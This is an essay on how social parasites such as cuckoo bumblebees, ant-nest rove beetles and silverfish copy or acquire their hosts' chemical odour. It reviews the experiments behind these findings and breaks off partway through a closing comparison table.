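A cuckoo bumblebee has to get past a colony's workers and then live among them. Most cuckoo bees are solitary, as are most bees; only about 10% of the world's roughly 20,000 bee species are social, according to Science Connected Magazine's *Parasitic Bees* (2016). A solitary cuckoo female enters a nest built by a single mother and lays an egg there, with no workers to check her odour. Lhomme and Hines (2018), in *Ecology and Evolution of Cuckoo Bumble Bees*, count 28 species of cuckoo bumblebee (*Psithyrus*). They have no workers of their own, lack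 pollen baskets on their hind legs and make too little wax to build a nest.

### Choosing a nest

Cuckoo females come out of hibernation later than their hosts and feed on flowers until their ovaries develop. The delay varies widely. Observers have seen *Bombus ashtoni* females about two days after the queens of one host, *B. affinis*, and *B. citrinus* females about 46 days after their host queens. Waiting probably helps the parasite avoid some nests that would fail early, because between 50 and 86% of bumblebee nests fail before the first workers emerge.

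The female then looks for a nest by smell. Host workers leave hydrocarbons and esters on the ground as they walk out of the nest, and use these footprints to find the entrance again. Ayasse's group washed footprints from a plastic tube that worker bees had walked through in the laboratory, separated the compounds into two fractions and offered them to cuckoo females in a Y-shaped tube (Ayasse 2014, *Chemische Kommunikation bei Hummeln*). The females were *B. vestalis*, which specialises on *B. terrestris*, and *B. bohemicus*, which also uses two related hosts. Kreuter and colleagues (2010), in *Specialist Bombus vestalis and generalist Bombus bohemicus use different odour cues*, report that the specialist used a complex blend of compounds, while the generalist needed only those that all its hosts share.

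Such a broad rule may lead to mistakes. Researchers once found 47 dead females of *B. insularis*, which parasitises many bumblebee species, in front of honeybee hives. Lhomme and Hines suggest that these females could not tell the hives from bumblebee nests, although they may also have come to steal honey.

The parasite also needs a colony with enough workers to rear her young, but the workers of a large colony may kill her. Sramkova and Ayasse (2009), in *Chemical ecology involved in invasion success of the cuckoo bumblebee Psithyrus vestalis*, measured this risk by putting a *B. vestalis* female in a food box connected to a *B. terrestris* colony and letting her decide whether to enter. They counted a takeover as successful if she built two egg cells and laid eggs in them.

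| Workers in the colony | Colonies entered | Successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | All |
| 20 | 9 | About two in three |
| 50 | 4 | None |

Ayasse's 2014 review gives the survival rate in colonies of 20 workers as about 30%, but in the original paper that is roughly the death rate. Sramkova and Ayasse think a colony of 10 to 15 workers would suit the parasite best, though they did not test that size.

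Other species also succeed less often in colonies with more workers. *B. citrinus* took over every colony that had no workers but only 20% of those with more than 40. When Hoffer put *B. campestris* and *B. rupestris* females into host colonies in 1889, none succeeded in a colony of more than 100 workers.

Takeovers can still be common in the field. Lhomme and Hines cite surveys in which *B. bohemicus* had occupied 28% of *B. lucorum* nests and *B. vestalis* had occupied 33–50% of *B. terrestris* nests, or nearly 79% in another study. These figures don't measure how often an individual female succeeds, because several may have tried the same nest and the surveys don't count females that died.

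### Matching the odour of the host species

In *Host Specific Social Parasites (Psithyrus) Indicate Chemical Recognition System in Bumblebees*, Martin, Carruthers and colleagues (2010) compared the hydrocarbons of nine nest-building bumblebee species and five cuckoo species. They took the hydrocarbons from the wings and Dufour's glands of 76 females from Finland, England and Ireland, and from the bodies of 19 dried cuckoo females in private collections.

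The useful differences were in the alkenes, which can have the same length but a double bond in different places. Each host species had its own pattern of bond positions, which varied little from country to country. Most of the alkenes in *B. pascuorum* and its parasite *B. campestris* have the bond at the ninth carbon, while most of those in *B. lapidarius* and its parasite *B. rupestris* have it at the seventh. The five cuckoos are close relatives, but their hosts belong to four different subgenera, so common ancestry probably doesn't explain the match.

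Martin and colleagues infer that the cuckoos make these compounds themselves, which would be chemical mimicry. Their best evidence is that the Dufour's gland, which contains only hydrocarbons the bee has made, had the same pattern as the wings. They also argue that 82 of 95 cuckoo females were still searching for a nest when caught, but that figure must be wrong as stated, because the study had only 95 bees in total, including hosts.

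Even a close match in alkene pattern solves only part of the parasite's problem, because the pattern identifies the species and not the colony. The study also did not test how workers react to the patterns.

Many cuckoo females hide under the brood after entering, which Lhomme and Hines think gives them time to pick up the colony's odour. *B. sylvestris* may rely on this more than most. Dronnet, Simon and colleagues (*Bumblebee inquilinism in Bombus (Fernaldaepsithyrus) sylvestris*, 2005) introduced females to colonies of a natural host, *B. pratorum*, and of *B. terrestris*, which it does not normally use. The females behaved peacefully and had no chemical signature on entry, but later acquired one like the host colony's. This suggests that they enter chemically insignificant and then camouflage themselves. This strategy is probably not the rule in *Psithyrus*, because the cuckoos that Martin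 and colleagues sampled carried more hydrocarbon on average than the nest-building species did.

The evidence on *B. vestalis* conflicts. Lhomme and Hines, citing a 2009 dissertation, write that it mimics *B. terrestris* perfectly. Martin and colleagues found that it resembled a rare odour type present in only three of their *B. terrestris*, and that the rest had a very different pattern. Both could be right if *B. vestalis* females adjust their odour after entering the host nest. *The genome sequence of the Vestal Cuckoo Bee* (2025) may help to identify the enzymes that place the double bonds and show which patterns the bee can make on its own.

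### Repellents

In 2003 Zimma and colleagues identified the first repellent known in bumblebees. They separated the volatile compounds from the surface of female *B. norvegicus*, a parasite of *B. hypnorum*, and passed each one over the antenna of a host worker. Fifteen compounds produced an electrical response in the antenna. The most abundant of these was dodecyl acetate, which starved host workers avoided both in a synthetic mixture and on its own.

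Workers defending a nest may respond differently, as with the honey test on the Amazon ant secretion. Some slave-making *Formica* ants also spray dodecyl acetate, among other compounds, during raids.

Martin and colleagues then looked for the repellent dodecyl acetate in their five cuckoo species. They expected species that mimic their hosts to have little use for it, and found it only in the three whose alkenes poorly match those of a main host. The table combines their results with Lhomme and Hines's accounts of behaviour and the work on *B. norvegicus*.

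| Cuckoo and main host | Match in alkenes | Dodecyl acetate | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B. campestris*, *B. pascuorum* | Close | None in 2 females | Peaceful; sometimes lives beside the host queen |
| *B. rupestris*, *B. lapidarius* | Close | None in 3 females | Accounts conflict |
| *B. vestalis*, *B. terrestris* | Poor, except with a rare odour type | In both females tested | Workers attack fiercely |
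| *B. bohemicus*, *B. lucorum* | Partial; closer in Britain than in Finland | In all 6 females | Aggressive |
| *B. sylvestris*, *B. pratorum* | Poor; closer to two rarer British hosts | In all 3 females | Often peaceful; host queen may survive |
| *B. norvegicus*, *B. hypnorum* | Not compared | Main volatile on the body | Workers attack |

This pattern is based on few species. If three of five species carry a repellent and three of five match their hosts poorly, the same three would be in both groups by chance one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still because *B. vestalis* and *B. bohemicus* are closely related and may have inherited the repellent from the same ancestor.

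A species' behaviour does not always match its chemistry. *B. sylvestris* carries the repellent yet can enter quietly. Sources also disagree about *B. rupestris*. Martin and colleagues describe its encounters with its host as non-aggressive, whereas Lhomme and Hines use it as their example of an aggressive invader, though both cite Sladen's 1912 book.

### How much depends on force and timing?

Cuckoo females are built for fighting, with thick cuticles, strong jaws, a heavy sting and tough membranes between their body segments, where a sting might otherwise get through. When a *B. vestalis* female enters a nest, workers pile onto her, biting and stinging, and sometimes kill one another in the struggle. Lhomme and Hines say her armour means she rarely dies. That can only be true of small colonies, because all four females that entered colonies of 50 workers died.

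Armour also doesn't protect cuckoo bumblebees from honey. Workers and queens of *B. fervidus* swallow honey from their stores and regurgitate it over the intruder, which gets stuck and usually dies. They may use this defence against any invader.

Ordinary bumblebee queens have none of the special weapons of *Psithyrus*, yet they often enter a nest of their own or a related species, kill the queen and take over her brood. In one study this had happened in nearly 10% of nests. These takeovers suggest that ordinary strength is often enough against a small colony. They don't show that disguise is unnecessary, because a queen that invades her own species already has the right species odour.

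The takeover trials also suggest that colony size matters. A *B. vestalis* female has the same armour and repellent whether she meets five workers or 50, but her chances fall from very good to very poor. Her odour may still matter, because a larger colony also has more workers that might detect her. If each worker added a 2% risk of a fatal attack, takeovers would succeed in about 90% of colonies with five workers, 67% with 20 and 36% with 50. With so few trials, the actual results do not clearly differ from this pattern, so we cannot tell from them whether large colonies overpower the parasite or are harder to fool.

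Larger colonies usually also have older workers, which tend to be more aggressive. Researchers could separate the effects of age and number by assembling colonies of equal size from young or old workers. Because dead bees cannot use force, researchers could estimate how much disguise helps by placing dead cuckoo females and dead host-species bees from other colonies into these colonies and counting the attacks on each.

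For *B. vestalis*, the best-studied species, timing and a small host colony probably matter most, and armour and repellent probably help the female survive the first attack. Disguise may matter more in other species. No one has seen *B. pensylvanicus* workers attack *B. variabilis* females in colonies of any size, but this parasite may wait until the host queen's control over her workers has weakened.

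### Taking the queen's place

Once inside, most cuckoo females kill the host queen. When a queen dies or loses control, bumblebee workers begin to lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Laying workers also eat eggs that are not their own. The parasite therefore needs the workers to stay alive but infertile.

*B. vestalis* females kill some likely rivals early. According to Ayasse, they killed more than half of the workers older than two days and about 30% of those that had just emerged, while workers that emerged after the takeover survived. Before the invasion, the workers that later died carried an average of 22.7 micrograms of scent, and the survivors carried 8.6. Sramkova and Ayasse conclude that the parasite uses odour to identify the workers most likely to reproduce.

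However, the older workers may have died because they were the ones that attacked her. Their strong scent would then reflect their age and play no part in her choice. Putting the scent of older workers on young ones would test this. The chemical comparison also came from only two colonies, because the parasites failed to take over the other two.

The survivors' odour increased to 45.2 micrograms within a day of the invasion. Some of that rise is normal, since the amount in undisturbed colonies grows from 6.9 micrograms at emergence to 38.8 at three or four days. The workers could have produced the rest, perhaps while competing for dominance, or it could have come from the parasite. She grips workers and rubs against them, which may spread her own compounds through the colony.

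The parasite seems to keep workers from laying eggs by imitating the queen. In *B. terrestris*, the quantities of some hydrocarbons and four waxy esters rise as a female's ovaries develop, so workers can smell whether a queen is fertile. In *How the social parasitic bumblebee Bombus bohemicus sneaks into power of reproduction*, Kreuter, Bunk and colleagues (2012) kept newly emerged *B. terrestris* workers with *B. bohemicus* females and found that the workers' ovaries did not develop normally while under the parasite's direct influence. The parasites' odour also shifted towards that of the host queens, so the colony still had a fertility signal after the real queen was dead.

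An earlier comparison by Vergara and colleagues, cited by Lhomme and Hines, found that *B. vestalis* suppressed workers' ovaries about as well as a *B. terrestris* queen did. The result for *B. bohemicus* was unclear, because groups with this species did not differ significantly from groups with a queen or groups without one. The 2012 experiment is better evidence that *B. bohemicus* suppresses workers' ovaries.

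How the suppression works is less certain. Ayasse reports that it requires physical contact, and suggests that chemicals pass directly from parasite to worker. But contact also lets the parasite use force. Applying her odour to workers with no parasite present would show whether the chemicals alone are enough.

Part of the resemblance may also be inherited rather than copied. The parasite is a fertile bumblebee herself, and her ancestors presumably signalled fertility in much the same way as other bumblebees. She could therefore acquire some of the host queen's odour as her own ovaries develop, without any special adaptation to the host. Comparing her odour with that of fertile queens from bumblebee species that *B. bohemicus* does not parasitise would help to distinguish inherited similarity from a match to the host.

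In either case the signal misleads the workers, because not laying eggs can benefit them only if the young they rear are relatives. The deception also tends to wear off towards the end of the season, when many workers start laying and often kill the cuckoo female or drive her out.

### Young parasites among older workers

By then she may already have produced many offspring. Cuckoo females have 6 to 18 egg-producing tubes in each ovary, compared with four in other bumblebees, and put three or four times as many eggs in each wax cell. They destroy host eggs and throw out young larvae to make room. Hydrocarbons like those in the Dufour's gland also occur on bumblebee eggs, so a matching odour might protect the parasite's eggs. When Lhomme and Hines wrote their review, though, nobody had tested whether the parasite's eggs or larvae are disguised.

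When cuckoo offspring emerge as adults, they face more workers than their mother did, and the workers are older. Young females have their mother's armour and may benefit from the faint odour of newly emerged bees. Males have no sting and no Dufour's gland repellent, and within a day of emerging their heads already produce the distinctive scent they later use to attract mates.

That scent appears to protect them. Lhomme, Ayasse and colleagues (2012), in *Born in an Alien Nest*, extracted it from the heads of *B. vestalis* males and put about a sixteenth of one male's extract on a glass ball. They placed the ball in a *B. terrestris* colony for five minutes and filmed the workers. For comparison, they tested extracts from males of *B. terrestris* and of *B. pascuorum*, which is not a parasite, as well as solvent alone and a clean ball. They used four unparasitised colonies, four with a *B.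 vestalis* female, and four with a *B. vestalis* female whose sons had emerged. Each colony had about 50 workers. The observer who scored the films did not know what was on each ball.

In the unparasitised colonies, workers attacked the balls with parasite scent less than the other balls and backed away from them more. The retreats indicate that the scent repels workers rather than calming them. All the extracts from a species came from males of one colony, so the strength of the effect may vary in other colonies. *A scent shield to survive* (Lhomme, Ayasse and colleagues, 2015) later reported six compounds in the males' secretion that host antennae detect. One of them, tetradecyl acetate, repelled starved workers on its own and is probably the main ingredient.

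Workers in parasitised colonies were less aggressive, even towards the other balls. The mother may have killed the most aggressive workers, or her odour may have broadened the template of those that remained. The loss of the host queen could also have played a part, because only the unparasitised colonies still had one. Lhomme and colleagues doubt this, since *B. terrestris* workers without a queen usually become more aggressive. Still, queenless colonies with no parasite would have been a better control.

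In colonies where males had already emerged, workers retreated from the parasite scent less often, probably because they had become used to it. They did not become more aggressive, so familiarity with the scent may protect males that emerge later, even though it repels workers less.

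## Rove beetles that ants feed as nestmates

Cuckoo bumblebees, like most of the parasites described so far, are related to their hosts, so they may have inherited some of the resemblance. Rove beetles are not closely related to ants, so one that smells like an ant has either evolved to produce the odour itself or acquired it from the ants.

Dozens of lineages in the rove beetle subfamily Aleocharinae have independently moved into ant colonies. Their free-living relatives are predators that defend themselves against ants. *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22* (Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these beetle species that live with the same ant species but differ in how far into its nest they get.

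### Three beetles with the same host

The host is the velvety tree ant, *Liometopum occidentale*, whose colonies in Southern California contain about a million aggressive workers. The beetles are *Platyusa sonomae*, *Liometoxenus newtonarum* and *Sceptobius lativentris*. Their last common ancestor lived about 89 million years ago and was probably free-living, so each lineage must have adapted to ants separately. In eight years of fieldwork, the researchers found these beetles only with this ant.

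All three beetles carry nearly every hydrocarbon found on the ants, although *Platyusa* and *Liometoxenus* also have a few alkenes that the ants lack. To measure how closely a beetle matches its colony, Naragon and colleagues converted each profile to proportions and calculated the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity between the beetle and the average worker. If *p* and *q* are the proportions of each compound in the two profiles, this is

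½ Σ |*p* − *q*|,

which is 0 for identical blends and 1 for blends with no compound in common. *Sceptobius* beetles were no further from the colony average than the ants themselves were. The other two were measurably further away, and *Platyusa* was the furthest. Because the measure uses proportions, it shows whether a beetle has the right blend, but not whether it has the right amount.

| Beetle | Match to the host colony | Source of its hydrocarbons | Where it mostly lives | What it eats |
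|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Platyusa* | Approximate | Makes its own | Nest entrances and trails | Adult ants |
| *Liometoxenus* | Closer, with some extra alkenes | Probably makes some and takes some from ants | Nest entrances and trails | Adult ants |
| *Sceptobius* | As close as a worker | Takes them from ants | Inside the nest | Ant eggs and larvae, and food from workers' mouths |

The beetle with the most accurate odour also has the best access, but three species are too few to establish a rule. An accurate odour may let *Sceptobius* live among the brood, but living in close contact with ants would also make its odour more accurate.

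It is also unclear how closely a beetle's odour has to match the colony's. *Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis* (Wagner, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports that even distant colonies of this ant show limited aggression towards each other. If workers tolerate ants from other colonies, they might also tolerate a beetle whose odour doesn't quite match their own.

### Making the odour or taking it

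Naragon and colleagues first looked at the carbon in the hydrocarbons. Carbon has two stable forms, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13, and their ratio in an animal's tissues depends partly on its diet. Chemists express the ratio as

δ¹³C = (*R*<sub>sample</sub> / *R*<sub>standard</sub> − 1) × 1,000,

where *R* is the amount of carbon-13 divided by the amount of carbon-12. If the same hydrocarbon has different values on a beetle and an ant from one colony, the two insects probably made it separately.

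The test needs more material than one insect carries, so the researchers pooled extracts from 20 *Platyusa* and 20 ants and repeated this four times. They could measure three hydrocarbons that both species carry, and in all three the beetle's value differed from the ant's by about 5 parts per thousand. In *Sceptobius*, by contrast, the values for five hydrocarbons overlapped with those of the ants.

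The difference in *Platyusa* is good evidence that it makes its own hydrocarbons. The overlap in *Sceptobius* is weaker evidence that it takes them from ants, because it eats ant brood and food that workers regurgitate. Any hydrocarbons it made from that diet might also have a carbon ratio similar to the ants'.

Two further experiments support the conclusion about *Platyusa*. The beetle can complete its life cycle in the laboratory without ants, fed on dead fruit flies, and adults kept this way still have a profile close to that of wild beetles. The researchers also injected adult beetles with double-stranded RNA to silence the gene for CYP4G, the enzyme that performs the last step in making hydrocarbons. The injected RNA causes cells to destroy the messenger RNA copied from that gene. Ten days later, these beetles had less of every hydrocarbon than beetles injected with a control RNA. *Platyusa*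 therefore produces an approximate copy of the ant's odour by chemical mimicry. It cannot adjust this copy to each colony, although its diet changes the proportions slightly.

To track hydrocarbons passing from ant to beetle, the researchers coated live ants with hydrocarbons labeled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They then kept each ant with a single beetle for 24 hours. A significant amount of the label reached *Sceptobius*, but almost none reached *Platyusa* or *Dalotia coriaria*, a free-living rove beetle used for comparison.

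The beetles' behaviour explains the difference. *Platyusa* spent less than 5% of its time touching the ant, about as little as *Dalotia*, whereas *Sceptobius* spent more than 30%. *Sceptobius* climbs onto a worker's back, grips her antennae in its jaws and scrapes its feet over her body and then over its own. Its feet have dense bristles that probably help it pick up wax. This chemical camouflage lets the beetle acquire whatever blend the colony has at the time.

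*Liometoxenus* may be doing something similar when it crawls under workers and rubs its back against them. It also releases a vapour that appears to intoxicate the ants, which could make this contact safer. Nobody has traced its hydrocarbons in the same way, so the mixed origin in the table is inferred from its behaviour and its extra alkenes.

### A beetle that stops making its own wax

*Sceptobius* has a complete and apparently working set of genes for making hydrocarbons, which is surprising because it gets hydrocarbons from ants. It uses these genes when it is young. The female lays very large eggs in damp soil at the nest entrance. The larvae live on what the egg supplied and pupate in the soil, and the new adults emerge after about two weeks with no ant wax to keep them from drying out.

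Naragon and colleagues raised beetles in soil without ants and found that new adults carry 31 hydrocarbons of their own, almost all of which also occur on the ants. Established beetles carry 73 hydrocarbons and about ten times as much wax. Activity of the CYP4G gene is highest when the adult emerges, falls to about 30% of its peak within three days and then declines until it is barely detectable. Genes for earlier steps in hydrocarbon production also become less active. So the beetle is losing its own odour at the age when it has to find an ant to groom.

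The shutdown probably matters because the beetle's own hydrocarbons would distort the colony odour it acquires. To estimate the effect, the researchers added the average hydrocarbon profile of a new adult to the profiles of established beetles. In a statistical comparison, most of the combined profiles fell outside the ants' range.

The change may still seem small to a worker. If the added wax is a tenth of what the beetle already carries, it makes up one eleventh of the new total, so the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity between the old and new profiles is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and lower if the two blends share compounds, as these do. But an adult that never stopped producing wax might accumulate more of its own than a new adult has. Ants can also be sensitive to small additions. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and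 colleagues, 2011) cites work in which carpenter ants attacked nestmates that carried a single extra compound.

The ideal test would be to keep the genes active in adult *Sceptobius* and see how workers responded. Naragon's group instead shut *Sceptobius* beetles in a vial for two hours with seven or eight *Platyusa*, which carry similar hydrocarbons and which *Sceptobius* will groom. This changed the *Sceptobius* profiles about as much as the calculated addition had. Each *Sceptobius* then spent five minutes with three ants from its own colony. The researchers scored every encounter, counting a bite twice as heavily as a threat with open jaws. The ants repeatedly attacked the beetles with the altered odour.

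This shows that contact with *Platyusa* can make ants stop accepting *Sceptobius*, probably because of the hydrocarbons it transfers. But *Platyusa* also produces a secretion that affects ants, and some of it could have rubbed off on *Sceptobius* in the crowded vial. The control beetles spent the two hours in empty vials, so comparing against them does not rule this out. Using *Platyusa* with a silenced CYP4G gene as the control would help separate the two explanations, since these beetles should transfer much less hydrocarbon but still produce the secretion.

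### Why *Sceptobius* cannot easily leave

A thin coat of wax is much more harmful to *Sceptobius* than it seems to be to the parasitic paper wasps. The beetle relies on wax from the ants for its disguise and to keep from drying out, and it soon loses this wax if it cannot groom. Isolated beetles died within 12 to 72 hours with hardly any hydrocarbons left, while others kept with ants in the same conditions survived for long periods. The isolated beetles did not start making hydrocarbons again.

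Naragon and colleagues measured how much the wax protects *Dalotia*, which normally makes its own. In dry air, half of the untreated *Dalotia* died within about 28 hours, while half of those with CYP4G silenced died within about five. A small amount of ant hydrocarbon on their bodies kept the silenced beetles alive moderately longer. Half of the *Sceptobius* taken from their ants and put in dry air died within 12 hours. Extra ant hydrocarbons moderately extended their lifespan, and higher humidity roughly doubled it.

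Water loss is therefore one reason why *Sceptobius* dies without ants, but it may not be the only one. In the longer isolation test, the beetles died within three days even at 90–95% relative humidity. Newly emerged beetles also died quickly on damp paper, even though they had some wax of their own. Naragon and colleagues note that insects can lose water even in humid air. Wagner and colleagues allow that the beetle's body may also depend on ants in other, unknown ways.

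The two changes that let *Sceptobius* into the nest now make it hard for the species to become free-living again. The table shows what should happen if evolution reversed one or both changes.

| | Adult is drawn to ants | Adult is not drawn to ants |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult stops making hydrocarbons** | Lives in the nest, as *Sceptobius* does now | Loses its wax and dries out |
| **Adult keeps making hydrocarbons** | Smells wrong and is attacked | Could live freely, as its ancestors did |

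Restoring hydrocarbon production alone, or removing the attraction to ants alone, would harm the beetle, although doing both might not. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that whether each change helps or harms depends on the other. If each mutation occurred independently in one beetle in a million, an invented rate, only one in a trillion would carry both. Selection would therefore usually eliminate one mutation before the other appeared beside it. Caltech's *Beetles Go Stealth Mode to Infiltrate Ant Societies* puts the probability of a return "close to zero".

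The argument is persuasive for mutations with large effects, but smaller steps might be less dangerous. A beetle that made a little hydrocarbon might still pass as a member of the colony, and the hydrocarbon might let it survive longer away from ants, which would make a weaker attraction less harmful. Testing this would require adding the beetle's own hydrocarbons in increasing doses to see how much the ants tolerate.

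*Sceptobius* also cannot fly and has lost the gland that most related beetles use for defence, both further obstacles to living without ants. Naragon and colleagues suspect that such losses usually happen once a lineage already depends on ants. *Platyusa* has kept the gland, makes its own wax and can live without ants in the laboratory, so it could more plausibly give up its host.

Naragon and colleagues suggest how such a trap could have evolved gradually, even though each half is harmful without the other, using the three beetles as examples of possible stages. An ancestor could first have lived at the edge of the colony with a rough copy of the ants' odour, as *Platyusa* does. Closer contact would then have given it some ant wax, as seems to happen in *Liometoxenus*. Once the ants supplied most of an adult's wax, mutations that shut down the beetle's own production would have done little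 harm and could have spread. However, the living species belong to separate lineages, so none of them shows what the ancestors of *Sceptobius* were like.

### What keeps *Sceptobius* to one ant species

In nature, *S. lativentris* lives only with the velvety tree ant, but Wagner and colleagues found that it is far less selective in the chemical cues it responds to. It groomed dead host workers, but ignored them after repeated washing in solvent had removed their surface chemicals. It also groomed *Platyusa* and *Liometoxenus*, which share the ant's hydrocarbons, and ignored the free-living *Dalotia*, which does not. Hydrocarbons therefore seem to trigger the grooming.

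Those of other ants work too. The researchers paired each beetle with one ant in the dark for two hours and counted the beetle as grooming when it stayed within three millimetres of the ant for at least 30 seconds. They had to block the jaws of the non-host ants, which would otherwise have killed most of the beetles within half an hour.

| Insect offered to *Sceptobius* | Relation to the usual host | Share of the trial spent grooming (95% confidence interval for the median) |
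|---|---|---|
| *Liometopum luctuosum* | Same genus | 55–82% |
| *Liometopum apiculatum* | Same genus | 7–32% |
| *Pogonomyrmex* | Different subfamily | 4–27% |
| *Formica* | Different subfamily | 4–21% |
| *Veromessor* | Different subfamily | 3–19% |
| Insects other than ants | Not ants | 0–0.2% |

A beetle paired with its usual host typically spent more than half of the trial grooming it. Beetles that groomed ants from other subfamilies took on those ants' hydrocarbon profiles, even though the ants' lineages separated from the host's roughly 95 to 100 million years ago. With *L. luctuosum*, a beetle's odour was halfway to its new partner's after 6 to 12 hours and matched it almost perfectly after 24.

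When beetles could choose between a live host worker and a live *L. luctuosum* worker, they spent slightly more time on the host. The preference disappeared when both ants were dead, so it may have come from how the live ants reacted to the beetle.

Wagner's remark in Caltech's account that "really any ant will do" fairly describes which ants *Sceptobius* will groom, but joining a nest is harder. The beetles survived in colonies of *L. luctuosum*, whose hydrocarbons are mostly the same as the usual host's but in different proportions. The evidence that they could join the more distant ants is much weaker, because those ants quickly killed the beetles when free to use their jaws.

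Wagner and colleagues propose that two external barriers keep the beetle with its host, one of which is distance. They built a zigzag course about four metres long between two host colonies and let beetles, but no ants, walk through it. None of the 12 beetles reached the other end, although they typically wandered more than 100 metres. Most died less than a metre from where they started, with very little wax left.

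In the forest, beetles can travel further by following the ants' foraging trails, where they can presumably stop to groom. Wagner's group painted rings of trail chemicals on glass, and *Sceptobius* followed them for tens to hundreds of metres. It also followed trails of *L. luctuosum*, and when offered both species' trails, it chose the more concentrated one. It ignored the trails of the Argentine ant, which contain different compounds. Following trails normally keeps a beetle among ants of the species it already smells like.

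The other barrier is the odour the beetle carries from its old colony. The researchers let host ants, non-host ants and beetles mix in a larger arena. Distantly related ants killed every beetle within hours. *L. luctuosum* did not, even in a trial with 250 of its workers and only 20 host ants. All the host ants were killed in that trial, but every beetle survived, groomed the *L. luctuosum* workers and joined their colony.

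A beetle might get past more distant ants if it had lost enough wax to go unnoticed but not enough to die. The researchers' computer model allows for such a switch. Whether such a wax level exists in nature is uncertain, since work on *Aphaenogaster senilis* showed that some ants can detect tiny amounts of hydrocarbon.

Field observations suggest that even a switch to *L. luctuosum* is rare. In the San Bernardino Mountains, the two *Liometopum* species nest within tens of metres of each other, but Wagner and colleagues found the beetles only with their usual host. The distance alone may explain this. The beetle could also depend on something else in the host's nest, or its eggs and young might do badly beside the nests of another species. The laboratory tests covered only adults, so they cannot show whether a beetle that switches would leave offspring.

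### Does the odour cause the acceptance?

*Sceptobius* beetles closely match the ants' odour, stay in constant contact with them and have access to the brood chamber, so the effect of the odour alone is hard to isolate. A silverfish allows a better test because it can survive away from ants long enough for researchers to remove its ant odour and then restore it.

The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila*, a wingless insect, steals food in colonies of the Southeast Asian army ant *Leptogenys distinguenda*. It rubs against workers, especially callows, the young workers, which are less aggressive than older ones. Von Beeren and colleagues coated 60 callows with a labelled hydrocarbon and kept them for three days with older workers, silverfish and woodlice. By the end, the silverfish carried a median of 44.6 nanograms of the label per square millimetre, almost the same as the 46.2 on the callows.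 The older workers had 10.6 and the woodlice almost none. Woodlice held the label when coated directly, so those in the nest lacked it because they had little contact with the ants.

The researchers then isolated other silverfish for six or nine days, with food but without ants. The amount of host hydrocarbon on them fell from about 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine, in different groups of animals. When the researchers returned the silverfish to their own colonies, workers attacked them more than they attacked silverfish that had never left.

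In one colony, von Beeren and colleagues measured both the odour of individual silverfish and the ants' aggression towards them. Again, the isolated silverfish smelled less like the ants and were attacked more. Workers seized 26% of the silverfish isolated for six days, compared with 4% of those that had stayed with the ants. The 26% figure depends heavily on one colony, where workers seized all eight isolated silverfish. In the other two colonies combined, they seized only about two of 30. The overall rise in aggression is better supported, because it occurred in every colony tested.

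Isolation could have changed more than the silverfish's odour, so the researchers put some silverfish with callows for 24 hours after six days alone. They regained much of their resemblance to the ants, and workers attacked them less. Isolation alone does not make an insect a target, since ant workers isolated in the same way kept their hydrocarbons and met almost no aggression on their return, with five hostile reactions in 2,777 encounters.

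Odour is the most likely cause of the change, but the test does not fully rule out behaviour. Isolated silverfish also ran from workers more often, and running may provoke a chase. A day with callows could have calmed them as well as restored their odour. Coating isolated silverfish with host hydrocarbons, without letting them meet any ants first, would show whether odour alone explains the change.

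This result counts against the idea that workers react only to foreign or excessive compounds. The isolated silverfish had less odour than before, and the researchers found no compounds on them that the ants lacked. Perhaps these workers notice when expected compounds are missing, or treat unusual proportions as foreign. Having little odour did not protect the silverfish, so *Sceptobius* may not be safe before its first grooming. Naragon's aggression test used beetles with the wrong odour, so it cannot show how workers treat a beetle with almost none.

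Von Beeren, Hashim and Witte reported in 2012 that *Gamasomorpha maschwitzi*, a spider that lives in nests of the same host, also picks up a labelled hydrocarbon from the ants and loses much of its host odour in isolation. Workers largely continued to tolerate the isolated spiders, although they punished a poor match in another guest. The spider may behave in a way that does not alarm the ants, or may have some other cue they accept. An animal can therefore take on its host's odour without depending on it for acceptance, so finding a chemical match is not enough to explain how a parasite gets in.

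### Glands and begging

When a worker ant inspects the rove beetle *Platyusa*, the beetle offers her a secretion from the tip of its abdomen. Naragon and colleagues think this may calm or distract her, though they have not analysed the secretion or tested its effect. A brief distraction may be enough, because the beetle spends little time with ants.

*Platyusa* belongs to the same tribe as *Lomechusa* and *Atemeles*, European beetles long known as guests of ants. Bert Hölldobler did the classic experiments on them in the 1960s and early 1970s. The species he called *Lomechusa strumosa* is now named *Lomechusoides strumosus*.

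Hölldobler's best-known subject, *Atemeles pubicollis*, spends the summer with *Formica* ants and the winter with *Myrmica* ants. When an adult approaches a new nest, it taps a worker with its antennae and raises the tip of its abdomen. The worker licks a secretion there, from what Hölldobler called the appeasement glands, and becomes less aggressive. She then licks the adoption glands along the sides of the abdomen and carries the beetle to the brood. Workers did not adopt beetles whose adoption glands Hölldobler had covered, so something from those glands seems to be necessary.

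The larvae also have attractive secretions. Workers carried paper dummies soaked in larval extract into the brood chamber, as they would real brood. A solvent extract can contain surface hydrocarbons as well as gland products, so this experiment does not show which the workers responded to. The experiments with the adults' glands are more specific, but they do not show whether the beetles also need a suitable odour once inside the nest. A beetle that changes host twice a year would in any case gain little from a fixed copy of one host's odour.

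Once accepted, the beetles use touch to get food. When a worker touches a beetle larva, it rears up and reaches for her mouthparts, as ant larvae do, and she regurgitates a drop. Hölldobler traced radioactively labelled food through the colony and found that beetle larvae received more of it than ant larvae did. An adult beetle drums on a worker with its antennae until she turns round, then taps her mouthparts with its forelegs.

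Ants beg each other for food with similar touches, which carry no information about the beggar's colony. Hölldobler could make a well-fed worker regurgitate by touching her mouthparts with a hair.

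## What the insect cases share, and what hosts can do

Most of these parasites use a secretion, a sound or force as well as odour, and their hosts have several ways of fighting back. The last column of the table covers only the disguise's disadvantages for the parasite.

| Parasite | How it deals with the colony's odour | Further weapon | How hosts resist | Cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
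| Amazon ants (*Polyergus*) | Queen hidden on entry, then probably steals the host queen's odour; captives taught | Jaws; a secretion that probably repels workers | Attack the queen, and tend to kill her if she has had no host queen to kill | She needs an established host queen as a source |
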